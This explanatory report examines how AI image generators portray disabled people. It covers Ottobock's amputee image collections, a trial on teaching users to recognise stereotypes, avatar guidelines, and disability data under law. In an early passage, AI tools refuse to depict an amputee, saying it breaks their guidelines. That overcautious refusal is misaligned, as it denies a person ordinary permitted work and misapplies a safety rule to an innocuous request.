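People with limb loss and limb differences have since used the same tool. In July 2026 Ottobock (2026), a German manufacturer of prostheses, released two collections of images and videos, one for upper limbs and one for lower limbs, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. In *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly*, an article for Microsoft's news site, Zerfass (2026) reports that each collection has about 400 images and up to 100 videos, and that more than 60 people contributed.

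Andreas Onea, a Paralympic swimmer and television presenter whose left arm ends at the shoulder, leads the upper-limb group. When he tried to make a picture of himself as an action figure, AI tools gave him half an arm or two arms. Sometimes they refused, on the grounds that depicting an amputee would break their guidelines. New photographs might correct the extra arm, but the refusals probably come from a safety rule, which the developer would have to change separately.

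Ottobock has a commercial interest in how people see prostheses. It is a listed company with around 420 clinics. The contributors used its products, and some of the pictures came from its image libraries. In the article, Zerfass also praises Onea's new Ottobock hand and mentions that several Ottobock products run on Microsoft's AI.

This could affect which bodies appear in the photographs, though it does not make the photographs inaccurate. ChatGPT drew Jess Smith with a metal arm she did not want. To learn to draw her without one, a generator would need pictures of people wearing no device, and a company that sells devices has less reason to collect those. The collections are open, so anyone can count how many such pictures they contain.

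The campaign also uses some old evidence. Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) says nearly 100% of AI images of disability show a manual wheelchair. That resembles the result for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but wheelchairs were less dominant in Lichtenberg and colleagues' newer test. The campaign's other main figure, from a 2025 analysis of 444 generated images of people in 37 occupations, is more persuasive. The analysis found nobody with a visible disability. If one worker in 50 had one, 444 independent images would show about nine such workers.

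Neither company reports any measured effect on a model. The collection can't improve a model's output until a developer trains the model on it, although Ottobock's press release says that AI systems will now have an accurate representation of amputees' lives. Zerfass quotes Anja Thieme, who oversees the project at Microsoft, as saying that good data can make up for a small quantity. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of an open generator on the collection and another on 800 ordinary photographs. People with limb differences who had not contributed could then judge both sets of results without knowing which was which.

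### Teaching users to notice stereotypes

People who need a picture now, for a school leaflet for example, have to use the image generators that already exist. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an interface could help them reject stereotypes. The researchers recruited 103 people in the United States, about two-thirds of them non-disabled, and asked them to imagine preparing a presentation about disabled people.

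Each participant rated ten images made with DALL·E 3. Eight contained stereotypes, two from each of four types:

- images that invite pity;
- extraordinary or extreme images, such as superheroes;
- images centred on medicine or death;
- images that show assistive devices wrongly or focus on the device instead of the person.

The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read a page explaining the stereotypes, with examples. Another saw comments on each image from a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, which looked for the same stereotypes. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither. Everyone then saw their original ratings and could change them.

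The table shows the estimated effects. A negative β means ratings fell more, or rose less, than without the intervention. The first two rows cover only the images with stereotypes.

| Rating | Teaching page: β | p | AI feedback: β | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the image | −0.62 | 0.01 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| Quality of the representation | −0.48 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in own judgement | −1.65 | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

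The teaching page made people less willing to use stereotyped images. The average rating fell by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in both groups that read it. The odds of giving a lower rating rose by a factor of about 1.86 (β = 0.62 in log-odds; 95% confidence interval for the factor about 1.1 to 3.0). Mack and colleagues describe this as being "about 85% more likely" to give a lower rating, which makes the effect sound larger than it is, because a 50% chance of a lower rating would rise to only 65%.

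The trial is good evidence of a small, immediate effect on what people say they would do. Participants had just read which images to avoid, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial did not measure which pictures people used a month later. The fall in confidence may be a good sign, because judging these images is harder than it first looks.

AI feedback had no detectable effect, although more than three-quarters of those who saw it called it helpful or very helpful. One reason is that the feedback was often wrong. The researchers found stereotypes in 40 of the 50 study images. The AI missed them entirely in 17 of those 40 and reported stereotypes in two of the other ten. When the feedback was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match it more than half the time. A better model might help, but users would probably follow its mistakes too.

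### Why some users wanted people to "look" disabled

Some participants recognised a stereotype and still wanted the picture. One said the wheelchair was all they needed to make a decision. Others rejected a picture of someone with bipolar disorder at a grocery shop because the person did not look disabled enough. One participant thought a happy person in a waiting room did not seem like someone with epilepsy, and another wanted to see a seizure.

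The task encouraged this because a presentation about disability needs pictures that look relevant. Participants might have accepted the ordinary shopper in a leaflet about shopping. A person signing or an accurately depicted hearing aid could also signal disability without showing distress.

In a separate set of interviews, one of the ten participants thought it was unrealistic to show a disabled man working independently at a computer, believing that disabled people want or need help. Teaching someone to recognise a stereotype will not change their choice if they believe the stereotype is true.

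Disabled people sometimes wanted images that the researchers' rules would have discouraged. A woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful picture because it showed none of her anger or sleeplessness. She kept trying until she got one that did, and disagreed when the AI feedback warned her about pity. A rule against sad or angry faces would have kept her from showing her condition as she knew it.

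The ten interviewees made 119 images, and some could not get what they wanted even when they knew exactly what it was. One had learned from a blind client that some blind people put a finger inside a glass to feel when it is full. She asked for this in several ways, and after five failed images she began to doubt that anyone did it. Another interviewee asked for a person with one arm and kept getting pictures of people in slings. He asked for a prosthetic arm instead, which solved his problem but changed the body he had asked for.

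### Guidelines for avatars

In social virtual reality, where people meet as digital figures, users can control a body more directly than they can through a prompt. For *Inclusive Avatar Guidelines for People with Disabilities*, Zhang, Spencer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 60 disabled people about the avatars they would like. They combined the answers with earlier research to write 20 draft guidelines.

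A woman who walks with a limp wanted her avatar to limp but not to move more slowly than everyone else's. Perfect motion tracking would not give her this, because it would also reproduce her speed. Others feared that software would copy their tics and invite mockery. The guidelines therefore recommend letting users choose which movements an avatar copies, and giving every avatar the same abilities whatever it looks like.

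An avatar's assistive device should move accurately as well as have an accurate shape. One participant wanted a white cane to swing from side to side as the avatar walked. Another objected that games often use hospital wheelchairs, which have large handles for someone else to push, and wanted a chair that the avatar propels. The device should also fit the avatar, since an oversized wheelchair can make the person in it look like an accessory.

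Several guidelines deal with the menus. Participants preferred sliders to fixed options because sliders let them set a limb's exact length, which AJAHR and DreamAble cannot do. They wanted asymmetrical eyes to appear under "eyes" rather than in a special section for disabled people. They also wanted to be able to hide signs of disability quickly, for instance among strangers. Earlier diary studies found that some people with visibly disabled avatars faced harassment, including from users who mistook the avatars for jokes.

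Ten professional developers and designers then used the draft guidelines to examine five apps, including VRChat and Roblox. They recorded 109 violations, 47 cases where an app followed a guideline, and 38 cases in between. One app let users resize their avatar's eyes only together, not individually, and another charged for an avatar's wheelchair.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the 20 drafts to 17 by merging two into others and turning one into a general introduction. The developers had also asked for a definite list of devices and body parts to include, though one warned a list could hurt the people it left out. The final version names five categories of device as a minimum. Another developer said a feature for 1% of users would be hard to justify, so the researchers added figures on how many people are disabled.

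The evaluation shows that professionals can understand the guidelines and use them to find faults, but not that they will fix those faults or that fixing them would improve disabled users' experience.

### Standards and law

Voluntary guidelines leave the decision with the developer who doubts that 1% of users justify the cost. Canada has gone further with CAN/ASC-6.2, a national standard on accessible and equitable AI that a federal agency, Accessibility Standards Canada, published in 2025. It covers whether disabled people can use AI systems, whether they can help build them, and whether the systems treat them fairly. The standard is voluntary unless the government writes it into regulations.

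Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or deciding on benefits, to use sufficiently representative data. It also lets them process sensitive personal data, including health data, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

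A proposed Article 4a would extend this permission to use data beyond high-risk systems. *The Limits of Representation*, published on Verfassungsblog by the disability human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening, still listed it as a proposal in July 2026. The extension could matter for image generators, most of which fall outside the high-risk category, but it would not oblige anyone to make them draw disabled people accurately.

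### The case against collecting more disability data

Duell-Piening doubts that more data will solve the problem these laws address. Developers often fall back on health records, which describe a person's impairment but not their surroundings. Like Treviranus, she thinks many groups are too small and varied for a program to learn much about them. She argues that if the data cannot correct the bias, it is hard to claim that collecting it is necessary.

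People with the least typical bodies and lives face the greatest risk of having their personal details exposed. Researchers have extracted such details from trained models, and rare details may be easier to recover. Removing a name may not protect someone whose disability, migration background and sexual orientation together identify them.

Pressure to supply data can also take away people's choice. A disabled person may have good reasons not to disclose their disability, and a service with no alternative can force them to. Collecting data also requires categories, and an official category can remain in use after its original purpose has ended. Duell-Piening points out that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects individual autonomy and obliges governments to involve disabled people in decisions that affect them.

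Part of her argument is too broad, because disability data can reduce errors. Recordings of some dysarthric speakers helped a speech recogniser transcribe others more accurately. But it still failed on most words in severe cases, which fits her warning about people at the edge. Her scepticism is harder to answer for image generators, because nobody has measured the effect of the new collections.

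Informed consent deals with some of the danger. The organisation for people with vision impairments excluded photographs that showed strangers and asked friends and relatives for permission. The American lead avoided the problem of children's consent by asking adults for pictures from their own childhoods. But people can consent only to uses they can foresee, and a photograph is hard to withdraw once others have downloaded it.

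Community control goes further by letting an organisation set conditions for everyone who uses its data. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped the same three organisations write their own licences. The organisations started from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences with clauses that can require credit or forbid commercial use or altered versions. They adapted these clauses and added others on safeguarding, respectful representation and use in particular industries.

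The organisations had real abuses in mind, such as people using image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. Someone willing to do that is unlikely to obey a licence, and Choksi and colleagues report continuing worries about monitoring and enforcement. A licence that forbids all commercial use also shuts out the companies whose generators the organisations hope to improve.

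Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing* describes a lighter form of control, in which anyone can get the pictures for free after registering and agreeing to use them responsibly. Registration creates a record of who has the data, which would help once misuse is discovered but would not prevent it.

Synthetic data avoids exposing anyone, and Article 10 favours it where it is good enough. But developers would still need some real images to discover failures like that of a program trained on WheelPose, which drew legs on people who had none.

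But testing usually needs far less data than training, and an independent body could hold the test images without releasing them to developers. Duell-Piening also mentions personalisation as an alternative to classifying people. Personal settings are still sensitive, but they do not require placing the user in a category.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they improve results for disabled people. It includes the main technical remedies from the earlier experiments for comparison.

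| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training on disabled people's own data | Large drop in speech errors for new speakers | Severe speech disabilities still defeat the systems |
| 2 | Personal calibration | Better predictions from eight answers, and fewer speech errors for one man | Small studies, and extra work for the user |
| 3 | New labels and synthetic images for unusual limbs | Better recognition in real photographs | Few test images of rare prostheses, and no proof of practical benefit |
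| 4 | Teaching users about stereotypes | Randomised trial, with a fall of 0.6 points out of seven | Measures intentions only |
| 5 | Community scorers | Closer agreement with community leads than standard metrics | One rater per community |
| 6 | Avatar guidelines | Professionals found 109 violations | No test of effects on users |
| 7 | Community image collections | Detailed accounts of what three organisations want | No measured effect on a generator |
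| 8 | Standards and law | Legal duties and agreed procedures | No measured effect on AI systems |

The teaching trial has the best design for showing cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups. It ranks below the technical remedies because a correct transcript benefits disabled people more directly than a lower survey rating does. AI feedback is not in the table because it showed no effect in the same trial.

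A remedy may rank low because it is hard to test. Researchers cannot randomly assign the AI Act, but they could compare products before and after a rule takes effect. The makers of the image collections have less excuse, because they could run the fine-tuning test with the data they have already published.
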